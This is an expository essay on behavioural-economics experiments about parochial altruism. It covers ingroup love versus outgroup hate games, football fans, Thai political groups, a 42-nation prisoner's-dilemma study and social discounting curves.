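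Football clubs and parties differ from platoons in many ways besides rivalry. In *Group Membership, Competition, and Altruistic versus Antisocial Punishment*, Goette, Huffman and colleagues (2010) therefore added competition to the army experiments, which had 525 officers in total. Without competition, officers selectively punished defectors. When platoons competed, officers cooperated even more within their own platoon but also became willing to harm outsiders. Because the army had assigned the platoons at random, this is better evidence than the results from football fans that competition itself can turn protecting one's own group into hostility toward another.

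## Halevy and colleagues: helping one's own group versus harming the other

Competition made the Swiss officers willing to harm outsiders. In a real conflict, it is hard to tell whether people want to harm the other side or merely accept it, because the same act often helps one side and hurts the other. A man who seizes a well secures water for his own village and takes it from the next one. He may care about his own village, hate the other, or both.

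In *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation in intergroup conflict*, Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) introduced a game that separates the motive to help one's own group from the motive to harm the other group.

### One token, three options

Six players form two groups of three. Each player has a number of tokens and can keep them or put them into either of two pools. One pool helps the player's own group and leaves the other group alone. The other pool helps the player's group by exactly the same amount and takes money from the other group. A single token has these effects:

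| Option | The player | Each of two fellow members | Each of three outsiders | All six together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Harmless pool | +1 | +1 | 0 | +3 |
| Harmful pool | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose Anna has one token left. Putting it in either pool costs her 1 unit compared with keeping it, and gives her two fellow members 1 unit each. As with the strong option in Aaldering and Böhm's game, choosing the harmful pool therefore suggests that she wants the outsiders to lose money or her group to be further ahead (by 6 units in total instead of 3), but her choice doesn't show which.

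An older game, the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, had no harmless pool. The formula from Böhm and colleagues shows why that made choices hard to interpret. With α as the weight on fellow members' money and γ as the weight on outsiders' money, one token is worth this much to Anna:

Keep: 2

Harmless pool: 1 + 2α

Harmful pool: 1 + 2α − 3γ

Suppose Anna has α = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. In the older game, keeping a token is worth 2 to her and contributing it is worth 2.3, so she contributes and harms outsiders even though she wishes them mildly well. For Ben, who has α = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, contributing is worth only 1.9. He keeps his token to spare the outsiders, though his choice looks selfish. Once the harmless pool is available, both of them contribute to it. Only someone with a negative γ prefers the harmful pool to the harmless one. Adding the harmless pool should therefore reduce harm and raise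 total contributions, unless many people have a negative γ.

### What players chose

Weisel and Böhm (2015) report in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* that players put about 30% of their tokens into the harmful pool when it was the only pool, but about 6% when they also had a harmless one. Adding the harmless pool raised total contributions to between 35% and 55% across this experiment and a later one, so the harmless pool received most of the contributions.

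Some groups could talk among themselves before playing. Discussion increased cooperation within the group but did not affect competition with the other group, according to Abbink and Harris (2019) in *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups*. Talking may have different effects when a group has to reach a joint decision. In the joy of destruction game, a player can give up 10% of their own payment to cut another player's by half. Groups behaved more antisocially in this game than individuals did, according to a research column reposted by Naked Capitalism (2019).

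The two groups in the 2008 experiment had no history with each other. In *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" in Repeated Interaction Between Groups*, Halevy, Weisel and Bornstein (2012) had groups of three play each other repeatedly. They gave some groups a history of conflict by leaving out the harmless pool for the first several rounds, so players could help their own group only by hurting the other. When the harmless pool became available, these players still preferred it. Across the two studies, players put only 4% to 6% into the harmful pool when they had a choice.

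This is hard to reconcile with the choices of the boys in Bristol, who gave up points for their own group to keep it ahead. Halevy's players could double their group's lead without giving up anything more, and they rarely did. But in the matrix where the boys leaned toward a larger lead, they were only giving an outsider a smaller payment, whereas Halevy's players had to take money away. Perhaps people mind taking from outsiders much more than giving them less.

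### Harming a rival and refusing to help one

Weisel and Böhm tested this by adding a third version of the game, in which one pool helps only the player's own group and the other helps both groups. The player pays the same and fellow members receive the same either way, so someone who chooses the first pool is withholding help that the other group could have received at no extra cost.

Their first study involved 395 fans of four German football clubs. Each fan was in a group of three supporters of the same club, paired with another group that supported the same club, an ordinary competitor or an old rival, such as Schalke for fans of Dortmund. Each fan had €40 to keep or contribute to a pool. Contributing gave €20 to each member of the fan's own group. Each member of the other group lost €20, gained €20 or was unaffected, depending on the version of the game and which pool received the money.

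The second study involved 1,550 students who each supported one of four mainstream German parties. They faced supporters of their own party, its usual coalition partner, an opposing mainstream party, or the NPD, a far-right party that supporters of all four mainstream parties considered morally opposed to them.

The table gives the share of contributors who chose the option that was worse for the outsiders, calculated from the coefficients of Weisel and Böhm's statistical model:

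| Other group | Fans: harmed | Fans: withheld help | Students: harmed | Students: withheld help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same club or party | 33% | 13% | 11% | 15% |
| Weak rival | 22% | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| Strong rival | 33% | 67% | 17% | 33% |
| Far-right party | – | – | 49% | 85% |

Rivalry had a large effect on whether people helped the other group, but no detectable effect on whether they harmed it, except when the other group supported the NPD. Even then, about half of the contributors used the harmless pool.

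The formula cannot explain this pattern. Someone with a negative γ should choose the worse option for outsiders in both versions, and someone with a positive γ should choose it in neither. Yet twice as many fans refused to help an old rival as chose to harm one. Weisel and Böhm suggest that people judge a harmful action more harshly than a failure to act with the same result, and that helping a rival group may lower a person's standing in their own. Nobody could lose standing in an anonymous online study, so the second explanation works only if people avoid helping rivals out of habit, much as in Yamagishi's account of favoritism.

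The fans' willingness to harm looks high compared with the 4% to 6% in Halevy's experiments. But fans harmed supporters of their own club about as often as supporters of their worst rivals (first row of the table), which hatred of a rival club cannot explain. Some of them may have treated the game as a contest to win, or misunderstood the payoffs. The samples were also small, with around 44 fans in each combination of game and opponent. And Weisel and Böhm paid only six of the 395 fans according to their decisions, so fans could expect to lose little money by being either spiteful or generous.

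The result for the NPD is harder to dismiss, because students almost never harmed supporters of their own party and the study was much larger. Harming NPD supporters need not be spiteful. A student may refuse to give them money because he worries about what they will do with it, but that worry can fully explain taking €20 from each of them only if he also thinks it useful to make them poorer.

### Red Shirts and Yellow Shirts

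In November 2010, Abbink and Harris ran an experiment with 466 students in Bangkok during a political conflict that had recently turned violent. About a third of the students supported the Red Shirts, a movement loyal to the exiled former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra. Another third supported the royalist Yellow Shirts, and the rest supported neither. Each student decided how much of 15,000 baht (about $500) to keep and how much to give to each of the three groups, which had around 20 members each in the room. Abbink and Harris then paid everyone according to one student's decision, chosen at random.

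In other sessions they called the groups A, B and "neither", so that students did not know the groups were political. The neutral students served as the baseline in both versions:

| Students | Gave own group more than neutrals | Gave other group less than neutrals | Gave other group more than neutrals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow Shirts | 66% | 52% | 7% |
| Red Shirts | 56% | 45% | 6% |
| Group A | 58% | 8% | 20% |
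| Group B | 54% | 5% | 15% |

Grouping students by letter was enough to make most of them favor their own group, though usually by a small amount. They treated the other group worse than the neutrals only when it was a real enemy. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu concluded from their meta-analysis that people in these games usually favor the ingroup without penalizing outsiders. These results fit that conclusion and identify real enemies as an exception. Abbink and Harris take their results as support for realistic conflict theory, which Sherif had tested at his holiday camps.

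The neutral students are a better baseline than Chen and Li's control group, since every participant in a session followed the same procedure. Some students may still have seen neutrals as potential allies and rewarded them for that. The figures may also understate the bias, because the 35 students who kept the whole sum count as impartial.

Participants in Bangkok could not destroy anyone's money. Students who gave less to the other side were withholding a gift, as the football fans were also willing to do to their rivals. Other studies provide evidence that people will pay to damage an enemy. Abbink and Harris cite an experiment in Slovakia by Michal Bauer and colleagues, in which destructive behavior was more contagious when its target belonged to an ethnic minority. They also cite work by Gönül Doğan, Luke Glowacki and Hannes Rusch with three small-scale societies in Ethiopia, where participants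 contributed more to a contest between teams when the opposing team came from a society that had a history of conflict with their own.

### Who stops when it hurts

Averages can hide differences between people, such as those between Shinada's cooperators and noncooperators. In *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups*, Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018) asked whether generally generous people are also the ones who avoid harming outsiders.

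Aaldering and colleagues first had students make nine hypothetical choices between ways of dividing points with a stranger. In one choice, the options were 500 points each; 560 for the student and 300 for the stranger; or 500 for the student and 100 for the stranger. Students who consistently chose the equal split were classed as prosocial, those who consistently chose the most points for themselves as individualists, and those who consistently chose the largest lead over the stranger as competitors. Only six of the 101 students in the first experiment were competitors, so the researchers combined them with the 41 individualists as "proselves".

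A computer then randomly assigned the students to Team Triangle or Team Square, each with four members. Each student divided ten units among a personal account, a pool for their own team and a pool for both teams. For half of the students, the team pool did not affect the other team, while for the other half, each unit in the team pool also cost every member of the other team money.

Prosocial students gave about 2 units less to their own team when their contributions hurt the other team. Proselves gave about the same either way. A second experiment with 174 students found the same pattern, with a drop of about 1.5 units among prosocials and none among proselves. Just before deciding, half of these students did a tiring task in which they named the ink color of a word that spelled a different color. The task made no difference, so prosocials' restraint does not seem to depend on careful thought.

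It is tempting to conclude that proselves are hostile to outsiders, but indifference explains their behavior just as well. Someone with a γ of zero gives the same amount to the team whatever happens to the other side. In a third experiment, Aaldering and colleagues offered 169 students a harmless team pool and a harmful one at the same time. The students divided their €10 as follows:

| Option | Average amount |
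| --- | --- |
| Kept | €4.04 |
| Harmless team pool | €2.94 |
| Pool for both teams | €2.11 |
| Harmful team pool | €0.91 |

The most prosocial students preferred the harmless team pool to the harmful one by about €2.62, but even the least prosocial preferred it by about €1.44. So self-interested people also mostly avoid hurting outsiders when they lose no money by it. Unlike them, prosocial people avoid it even when that means doing less for their own team.

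Prosocial students were still parochial. In one version of the third experiment, €1 in the pool for both teams gave 40 cents to each of the eight players, while €1 in the harmless team pool gave 50 cents to each of the four teammates. Moving a euro from the team pool to the common one would have cost the team 40 cents in total and given the other team €1.60. Prosocials gave no less to their team in this version than when the common pool paid only 25 cents each. Under the formula, someone with α = 0.5 prefers the team pool here only if γ is below about 0.16, which allows only a little goodwill toward outsiders.

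### How war could favor the combination

These experiments suggest that parochial altruism in the strict sense is rare, which fits poorly with Choi and Bowles's theory that it evolved through war. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans* notes that Darwin had already suggested that war between groups might have fostered cooperation within them. Choi and Bowles turned this idea into a model.

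Each individual in their simulations inherits two traits, one for being altruistic or not and one for being parochial or tolerant. Altruists benefit their whole group at a loss to themselves. Tolerant individuals gain from peaceful dealings with other groups, while parochial ones forgo those gains and make hostile encounters more likely. When war breaks out, only parochial altruists fight. The group with more fighters tends to win, and the winners' descendants take over places that belonged to the losers.

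A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a trait can spread this way even though its bearers die for it. Two groups of 20 go to war, and each loses a quarter of its fighters:

| | Fighters in group X | Fighters in group Y | Fighters overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the war | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| After the deaths | 9 of 17 (53%) | 3 of 19 (16%) | 12 of 36 (33%) |
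| If X's descendants replace Y | 53% | – | 53% |

Fighting lowers the share of fighters in both groups. The overall share rises only because X, which had more fighters, replaces Y. If X's descendants took over less than about 30% of Y's places, the overall share would end below the 40% it started from. In the model, fighters therefore spread only if wars are frequent and decisive and groups differ enough in their share of fighters.

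It also explains why neither trait succeeds alone. Tolerant altruists bear the costs of helping their group but win it no territory. Parochial individuals who are not altruists give up the gains from trade and provoke wars in which they will not fight. In the simulations, populations tended toward one of two states. Either parochial altruists and war were both common, or most individuals were tolerant and selfish and groups lived mostly in peace.

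The fighters may not be altruists. A fighter who helps group X win may also improve his own prospects, and if the improvement is large enough, self-interest alone would favor fighting. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans* lists such potential direct benefits among the pitfalls in interpreting these models.

### Does laboratory behavior fit the model?

A model can show that parochial altruism could have evolved, but not that it did. Yamagishi and Mifune (2016), in *Parochial altruism: does it explain modern human group psychology?*, therefore derived three predictions about how people should behave today if the theory were right. People should cooperate with their own group whether or not they expect anything in return. They should accept a personal loss to attack outsiders, even when the attack brings no advantage and is not retaliation. And those who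 cooperate most within their group should also be the most aggressive toward outsiders.

Yamagishi and Mifune found no support in laboratory experiments for unconditional cooperation. They based this partly on their own work, in which favoritism disappeared when the recipient did not know the giver's group. Aaldering and colleagues' results also suggest that cooperation is conditional, since students in all three experiments gave more to their team when they expected teammates to do the same. This is limited evidence, though, because people may simply assume that others will act as they do.

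Costly aggression that brings no advantage is rare in Halevy's game, but it occurs. Half of the contributing students harmed NPD supporters, and the football and politics enthusiasts in Schiller and colleagues' experiment paid to take money from rivals who had cooperated. A defender of the model could cite these cases as support, but a critic could reply that people were retaliating for events outside the laboratory, which no one-shot game can rule out.

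The third prediction matters most because the model requires the two traits to occur in the same people. The evidence is mostly unfavorable. In Aaldering and colleagues' first two experiments, prosocial people were the ones who held back when helping their team meant harming the other team. In the third, the amount a student put into the harmless team pool was almost unrelated to the amount they put into the harmful one (a correlation of −0.01). Both amounts came out of the same €10, which pushes the correlation down, so a weak positive link could still exist, though a strong one is unlikely.

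The best defense of the model is that Team Triangle was not at war with another group. People might have a disposition to hostility that appears only under threat, and the results from Bangkok and from the NPD supporters' opponents fit that idea. But realistic conflict theory also predicts hostility toward real enemies, and it does not assume an inherited link between hostility and altruism. To support Choi and Bowles in particular, researchers would have to find that the people who sacrifice most for their own side in a violent conflict are also the most eager to hurt the other side. Böhm and colleagues' samples included people recently exposed to such a conflict, and the combination of sacrifice and hostility was still rare.

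## Forty-two nations: cooperation with compatriots and foreigners

The experiments with German football fans, Swiss officers and Thai students used real groups, but each covered only one country. Nationality allows a wider test because almost everyone has one. It is also a loose tie, since most compatriots never meet. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) compares how people treat compatriots and foreigners in the prisoner's dilemma.

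### Twelve partners

In December 2018 a polling company recruited 18,411 people online, about 400 in most countries, and balanced the samples by age, gender and income. The 42 nations account for about 73% of the world's population, but members of online survey panels are not typical of their countries' populations. For example, only 24% of the participants in Pakistan were women.

Each participant made 12 decisions, each with a new partner, and never learned what any partner did. For each decision, participants had ten units, each worth two and a half minutes' pay at their country's average wage, and could send any number of them to the partner. Four partners were compatriots, four came from a set of 16 other countries, and four had no stated nationality. After each decision, participants said how much they expected the partner to send.

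Half of the decisions were public. Participants picked a nickname of two letters and two numbers, and knew that their choices would appear on a website under that name.

In most countries the money was hypothetical, but in Brazil, India and Poland, Romano and colleagues randomly chose some participants to be paid for one of their decisions. Payment made no detectable difference to how much people sent or how much they favored compatriots. That is reassuring, because anyone who makes 12 decisions in which the partner's nationality keeps changing can guess what the study is about, and people should be less willing to do what they think the researchers expect when it costs them money.

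### Less than a minute's pay

Participants sent about 41% of their units on average. They sent roughly 4.34 units to compatriots and 4.05 to the other two kinds of partner. At the study's exchange rate, the difference of about 0.29 units is worth about 44 seconds of average pay.

Romano and colleagues report this gap of 0.29 units as a d of 0.22. They appear to have divided it by the spread of individuals' gaps, which was 1.25 units (0.29 / 1.25 ≈ 0.23). Dividing by the spread of the amounts sent, which was 3.42 units in a pilot study, would give a d of about 0.08.

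The gap was small but remarkably widespread. It was positive in all 42 nations and statistically significant in 39. These are some of the figures, including the largest and smallest:

| Nation | Share of units sent | Favoritism (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Venezuela | 47% | 0.44 |
| Canada | 45% | 0.40 |
| China | 36% | 0.38 |
| United States | 48% | 0.23 |
| Japan | 34% | 0.16 |
| Nigeria | 41% | 0.06 |
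| Hong Kong | 38% | 0.06 |
| Peru | 44% | 0.05 |

### Do compatriots gain or do foreigners lose?

Cooperation with partners of unstated nationality provides a baseline. In *Political Ideology, Cooperation, and National Parochialism Across 42 Nations*, a companion paper on the same data, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2020) report that people did not cooperate less with foreigners than with these unidentified partners. By this measure, the favoritism consists of extra cooperation with compatriots.

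A partner of unstated nationality is an imperfect baseline, though. In the painting experiment by Vyas and colleagues, the unknown partner could easily have been a fellow group member, but in a survey that mentions many countries, someone of unstated nationality is probably a foreigner. Participants may have treated these partners and named foreigners alike because they assumed both were foreign. The safer conclusion is that naming a foreign country did not make people less generous.

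The result might have been different if the partner's country had been an enemy. The 16 foreign countries included Canada, Kenya, Sweden and Singapore, which few participants had reason to hate, and nobody could take money from a partner. Romano and colleagues accept that the prisoner's dilemma is not ideal for detecting a wish to harm outsiders. Their result is therefore compatible with the hostility that Red Shirts and Yellow Shirts showed toward each other in Bangkok.

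The earlier experiment by Romano and colleagues, in 17 countries, used the trust game, with participants playing both investor and trustee. The three kinds of partner were the same, but, surprisingly, participants trusted foreigners *more* than partners of unstated nationality. In a 2018 letter, *Giving decision-makers nondiagnostic person information promotes trust within and across nations*, De Dreu proposed that this was an effect of knowing something about a partner rather than an effect of groups. He argued that people hesitate to trust someone they know nothing about, and that any detail, even one as uninformative as a country, helps them see a partner as a person they are entitled to judge.

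De Dreu's explanation could apply to the main statistical test, which compared trust in compatriots with trust in foreigners and unidentified partners combined. Low trust in unidentified partners could produce a gap in that test even if people trusted compatriots and foreigners equally. But participants in the 17 countries also trusted compatriots more than foreigners, and De Dreu's explanation cannot account for that difference because participants knew which country these partners came from.

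An experiment with artificial groups suggests the opposite. In *Playing nice in the sandbox*, 344 people played a trust game with a random partner. They were then divided by their taste in paintings and played with a member of each group. Average trust was 0.559 before the division. Afterward it was 0.573 toward fellow members and 0.455 toward outsiders, so nearly the whole gap came from a drop in trust toward outsiders. However, the baseline round always came first. If trust fell between rounds for some other reason, such as boredom, the comparison would understate how much the division raised trust toward fellow members and overstate how much it lowered trust toward outsiders.

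People don't treat compatriots better in every kind of game. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* reports that people competed harder against compatriots than against foreigners in contests where one player invests in attack and the other in defense. In one of its studies, 400 people from the United Kingdom played both this contest and a trust game with a compatriot and with people from 14 foreign countries. They trusted compatriots more than foreigners but also competed more aggressively against compatriots. Compatriots may be more likely than foreigners to be partners, and also more likely to be rivals.

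### When the choices are public

If people favor compatriots to protect their reputation among them, they should do so only when others can see the choice. Romano and colleagues tested this prediction, which comes from the theory of Yamagishi, one of the team. Participants favored compatriots about as much in private as in public (p = 0.59). When choices were public, they sent slightly more to everyone, by about 0.12 units.

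Everett, Faber and Crockett had found the same pattern, but their study could have missed a modest change in the gap. The study by Romano and colleagues was large enough to detect a change of roughly 0.04 units, judging by the standard errors in the companion paper. Its weakness is that the public decisions were not very public, since nobody could identify a participant from a nickname such as "ab12". Publicity had an effect worth 18 seconds' pay, which suggests that few people cared much about it. The private decisions were private only in that no website displayed them. Romano and colleagues did not vary whether the partner knew the sender's nationality, which is what mattered in Yamagishi's experiments.

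The main result was the same in the 17-country experiment. Romano and colleagues found that participants in every society trusted and cooperated more with both compatriots and foreigners when their reputation was at stake. So concern for reputation seems to make people more cooperative in general, as unbounded indirect reciprocity predicts, and to do little to explain why they favor compatriots.

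Expectations explain only a small part of the favoritism toward compatriots. In the 42-nation data, people expected compatriots to send only about 0.10 units more than other partners, yet sent them 0.28 or 0.29 units more themselves. Romano and colleagues estimated that higher expectations accounted for 0.06 units, about a fifth of the gap. Swiss officers, by contrast, cooperated with members of other platoons almost as readily as with their own once their expectations were the same. Perhaps three weeks together in a platoon teach people more about what to expect of each other than sharing a nationality does.

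Social identity theory has somewhat more support here. *Identity and Institutions as Foundations of Ingroup Favoritism* reports a trust game with 3,236 people in 17 societies, in which those who identified more strongly with their nation also favored compatriots more. This is a correlation, and people may come to identify with a nation because they are used to relying on its members.

### How much do countries differ?

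Romano and colleagues conclude that favoritism toward compatriots varies very little between nations, which is true compared with the differences between individuals. The standard deviation of this favoritism was 1.25 units within nations and 0.13 between them, so nationality accounts for only about 1% of the variation. Men favored compatriots slightly more than women did, and people with less education slightly more than people with more. Conservatives showed slightly more favoritism than liberals, but the correlation was only about 0.02.

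The countries do differ, however. With around 400 people in each, chance alone would rarely move a national figure by more than 0.1, and Venezuela's d exceeds Peru's by 0.39. Favoritism was not detectably related to any of the factors that theories had proposed to explain such differences: the rule of law, government effectiveness, religiosity, the historical burden of infectious disease, and how easily people form new relationships. The 17-country study had similarly found no support for theories based on material security, religiosity and disease. With only 42 countries, these tests would usually miss a correlation weaker than about 0.4, so the results rule out strong links but not moderate ones.

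Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup did find more discrimination between minimal groups in countries with less effective governments. Both results may be right if poor institutions make people more willing to rely on whatever small group is available, but not on a nation whose institutions have failed them.

The overall share people sent varied considerably more between countries than favoritism did, from 34% in Japan to 49% in Bolivia. On average, Bolivians sent more to foreigners than Japanese participants sent to their own compatriots. People sent more in countries with less infectious disease in the past, more individualistic values and more fluid social relationships. Romano and colleagues had not planned the tests of these associations in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the tests of favoritism.

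The word "ubiquitous" in the paper's title applies to modern nations and online panels. Romano and colleagues point out that studies of less industrialized societies have found larger differences. Ross and Pisor conclude in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* that parochial altruism is not ubiquitous and depends on local conditions, including whether people perceive their groups as unequal. Some of the disagreement may come from the tasks. Many earlier studies asked participants to divide resources between an ingroup member and an outgroup member, which forces a comparison that the prisoner's dilemma does not.

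### Paintings against passports

Nationality produced less favoritism than a preference for Klee did in the experiment by Vyas and colleagues. Calculated from the spread of individual gaps, d was about 0.34 there. The corresponding figure for nationality is 0.22, or about 0.25 on average in the seven eurozone countries among the 42. One might expect the opposite, because countries have armies, languages and histories, and because the nationality study used a prisoner's dilemma, where favoritism is usually stronger than in the dictator game that Vyas and colleagues used.

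Two experiments could differ for many reasons, but a much larger comparison has a similar result. *Discrimination in the laboratory* (Lane, 2016) pooled 441 results from 77 studies in experimental economics. Discrimination was stronger between artificial groups than between ethnic or national ones, and stronger still between socially or geographically distinct groups.

Lane also found that groups discriminated significantly in only about a third of cases. Small experiments often miss small effects, so this need not conflict with the result for 39 of the 42 nations. If the true d were 0.2 everywhere and every experiment compared two sets of about 117 people, only a third of the results would be significant. The figure is therefore compatible with favoritism that is common but weak, or strong in some settings and absent in others.

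According to *Discrimination in the laboratory*, discrimination is also much stronger when people divide money between two passive recipients than in any other kind of task. Tajfel made this the standard task for artificial groups, so the task could explain some of the difference between artificial and national groups.

If the rest is genuine, the most plausible reason is that people have learned not to discriminate by nationality or ethnicity. Many consider it wrong to treat someone worse for being foreign, but people aren't taught the same about someone who prefers Kandinsky's paintings. Lane (2017) later studied discrimination and norms together in *Experiments on discrimination and social norms*. A norm would also explain why some real groups produce strong bias, since few German students would feel ashamed of refusing money to supporters of a far-right party. It would fit the smaller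 gap among educated people in the 42 nations too, if schools teach it. But people did not favor compatriots less in public, as they should have if they merely feared disapproval, so the norm would have to be one they follow even in private.

A second possible reason is that nationality suggests how wealthy someone is. A Canadian may want to help a fellow Canadian but also think that a Kenyan needs the money more, and the two motives would partly cancel out. A label based on paintings gives no such reason to help an outsider. If this explanation is right, people in rich countries should show less favoritism than people in poor ones, to whom most foreigners look rich. The 42-nation data don't show this pattern. The average d is 0.25 in the ten richest countries and 0.19 in the ten poorest, ranked by the national incomes that Romano and colleagues list. The difference is small enough to be chance,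 but it is in the opposite direction from the one expected. Beliefs about wealth may matter more when participants know that a partner comes from one particular poor country.

Comparisons with nationality may also overstate favoritism in artificial groups if participants take the sorting as a hint that the groups matter, as Gerard and Hoyt suspected. People notice nationality outside the laboratory, but they would not notice who liked Klee's paintings unless someone pointed it out.

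### The same people, three kinds of group

Comparisons between studies cannot settle this, because the studies differ in task, country and participants. A better approach is to measure both biases in the same people, which the Psychological Science Accelerator plans to do with a minimal group, a first cousin and a compatriot. *Large-scale cross-societal examination of real-and minimal-group biases* (Yang, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) sets out the plan and hypotheses but reports no results yet.

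Their first hypothesis is that the minimal-group effect will appear in every society, or at least that any exceptions will be few and small enough to be sampling error. They expect its strength to vary between cultures. Whether the three biases are correlated matters more for the theories. If they are, the laboratory effect is probably one expression of a general tendency to favor one's own. Otherwise, fifty years of experiments with paintings and coin flips may have measured something that has little to do with how people treat their family or their country.

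## Jones and Rachlin: how giving falls with social distance

A group label divides people into insiders and outsiders, but people feel much closer to some insiders than to others, as with a brother and a neighbor. Social discounting is the tendency to give up less for people who are more socially distant. The psychologists Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin measured it in *Social Discounting* (2006).

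### A list of a hundred people

Participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, with the closest in position 1. They then choose between some amount of money for themselves and $75 for the person at a given position. Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizability is not optional*, describe the procedure that researchers typically use. For the tenth person on her list, Anna might choose as follows:

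| Anna would get | Or person 10 would get | Anna's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $85 | $75 | Take the money |
| $75 | $75 | Take the money |
| $65 | $75 | Give |
| $55, $45 and so on down to $5 | $75 | Give |

Anna switches between $75 and $65, so researchers put her crossover point at $70. She would give up roughly that much, at most, for person 10 to receive $75. She then faces the same set of choices for people at other positions, such as 1, 2, 5, 20, 50 and 100. The amounts offered to her start above $75 because some people would rather see their closest friend get $75 than get $85 themselves.

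Some participants switch back and forth, for example by giving at $65, keeping at $55 and giving again at $45. Researchers call these participants inconsistent and often exclude them.

### The curve

Jones and Rachlin found that the amount people would give up fell along a hyperbola:

v = V / (1 + kN)

Here v is the most the person would give up, V is the undiscounted value of the reward, N is the recipient's position on the list, and k measures how steeply generosity declines. According to *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses*, Jones and Rachlin also tried an exponential curve, v = V·e^(−kN), which fitted their data less well.

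The two curves differ most for people far down the list. The table uses V = 75 in both. For the hyperbola k is 0.05, and for the exponential it is about 0.035, so that both reach half of $75 at position 20. These values are only for illustration:

| Position on the list | Hyperbola | Exponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $71.43 | $72.45 |
| 5 | $60.00 | $63.07 |
| 10 | $50.00 | $53.03 |
| 20 | $37.50 | $37.50 |
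| 50 | $21.43 | $13.26 |
| 100 | $12.50 | $2.34 |

The amount falls by the same percentage with each step down the list on the exponential curve, but by a shrinking percentage on the hyperbola. On the hyperbola, people therefore distinguish sharply between their closest friend and their tenth-closest, but hardly at all between the 91st person and the 100th (a difference of about $1).

The curve also fits into the formula from Böhm and colleagues. If Anna is indifferent between $v for herself and $75 for someone else, the weight she puts on that person's money is v/75. With k = 0.05, this weight is 0.95 for the closest person, 0.5 for the 20th closest and 0.17 for the 100th. A single weight for "the ingroup" would miss most of this variation.

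Jones and Rachlin point out that similar hyperbolas describe how people discount delayed or uncertain rewards. This has encouraged some scholars to look for a common mechanism, and others to treat social discounting as something like a law. But a group can follow a hyperbola on average even if none of its members do. Suppose each person has an exponential curve, e^(−λN), and the rates λ are exponentially distributed across the group with mean k. The average curve is then exactly 1/(1 + kN). A good fit to group averages is therefore weak evidence about how any one person weighs other people.

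Anna also can't split the money, which matters if people care about who ends up ahead. Chen and Li's estimates imply that a person puts almost no weight on a fellow group member's money when that member is ahead. Someone with those weights wouldn't give up even $5 to give a fellow Klee supporter $75, but might have been willing to share the sum.

### Named friends and real money

Jones and Rachlin's participants chose between hypothetical sums, as is common in this kind of research because large payments are expensive. Locey, Jones and Rachlin (2011) note in *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting* that experiments that pay real money usually offer less than is at stake in real life, and those with large rewards almost always use imaginary ones. The design also leaves open why people give more to those at the top of an imagined list. They may care more about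 their friends, or they may expect their friends to repay them.

Leider, Möbius and colleagues (2009), in *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks*, separated these reasons using real money and real friendships among Harvard undergraduates. To map the friendships, they had students in two dormitories list their ten best friends, and 569 of 806 did so. Students could earn a small payment whenever a friend they listed also named them. Social distance was the number of links between two students, so a friend was at distance 1 and a friend of a friend at distance 2.

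Some months later, students played dictator games with partners at different social distances, whom they knew by first and last name. They also played with a nameless partner from their own dormitory. Each student had 50 tokens to divide. In one version a token was worth 10 cents to the giver and 30 cents to the partner, and in another the values were reversed. Students made every decision twice, once in a private condition, where neither person would learn which decision had determined the payment, and once in a revealed condition, where both would.

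Expected repayment should matter only when giving creates something to share. If Anna gives up 10 cents so that Ben gets 30, he can later do her a favor worth 20 cents, and both end up 10 cents better off. If she gives up 30 cents so that he gets 10, any favor that makes up for her loss costs him more than he gained. A wish to look generous to one's friends should raise giving to them in both cases. The average numbers of tokens passed were:

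| Value of a token | Friend, private | Friend, revealed | Distance 4, private | Distance 4, revealed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 cents to giver, 30 to partner | 19.2 | 24.3 | 12.2 | 14.8 |
| 30 cents to giver, 10 to partner | 8.0 | 10.5 | 6.2 | 10.2 |

When giving created value, revealing the decision raised gifts to friends by about 5 tokens and gifts to distant partners by less than 3. When giving destroyed value, it raised gifts to friends no more than gifts to distant partners. Expected repayment predicts this pattern. But students gave more to everyone when the decision was revealed, even when giving destroyed value, so they probably also cared about looking generous, though no more with friends than with distant partners.

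Among pairs who were already friends, givers passed more tokens in the revealed condition if the two had more mutual friends. This further supports the repayment explanation, because someone who fails to repay a favor may lose those mutual friends too, which makes repayment more likely. The amount of time the pair spent together made no detectable difference.

Leider and colleagues call the extra generosity to friends that remains when decisions are private "directed altruism". They report that it raises giving to friends by 52% relative to strangers, and that the prospect of future dealings adds another 24% when giving creates value. Caring about friends therefore seems to matter about twice as much as expecting something back from them.

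These percentages are easy to misread. The 52% is the estimated gap between what a friend and a distant *named* partner received, as a share of what the *nameless* partner received. The estimate comes from a statistical model that accounts for players being unable to pass fewer than zero tokens. The nameless partner received 17.4 tokens on average, and a friend received only about 10% more.

Nameless partners received more than friends of friends did, even though a random dormmate would usually be more distant than a friend of a friend. Knowing a partner's name made people less generous, the reverse of what De Dreu's account of trust would suggest. Perhaps students deciding about several named partners gave less to the others to set their friend apart, which they had no reason to do when the partner was nameless. Whatever the reason, a curve that only declines with distance cannot place nameless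 partners correctly.

### One over distance

Goeree, McConnell and colleagues (2010), in *The 1/d Law of Giving*, also combined a map of friendships with dictator games, and found that giving was inversely proportional to social distance. If a friend (distance 1) receives $6, a friend of a friend receives $3 and someone at distance 3 receives $2. According to Leider and colleagues, the participants were teenage girls at one school who made their decisions anonymously.

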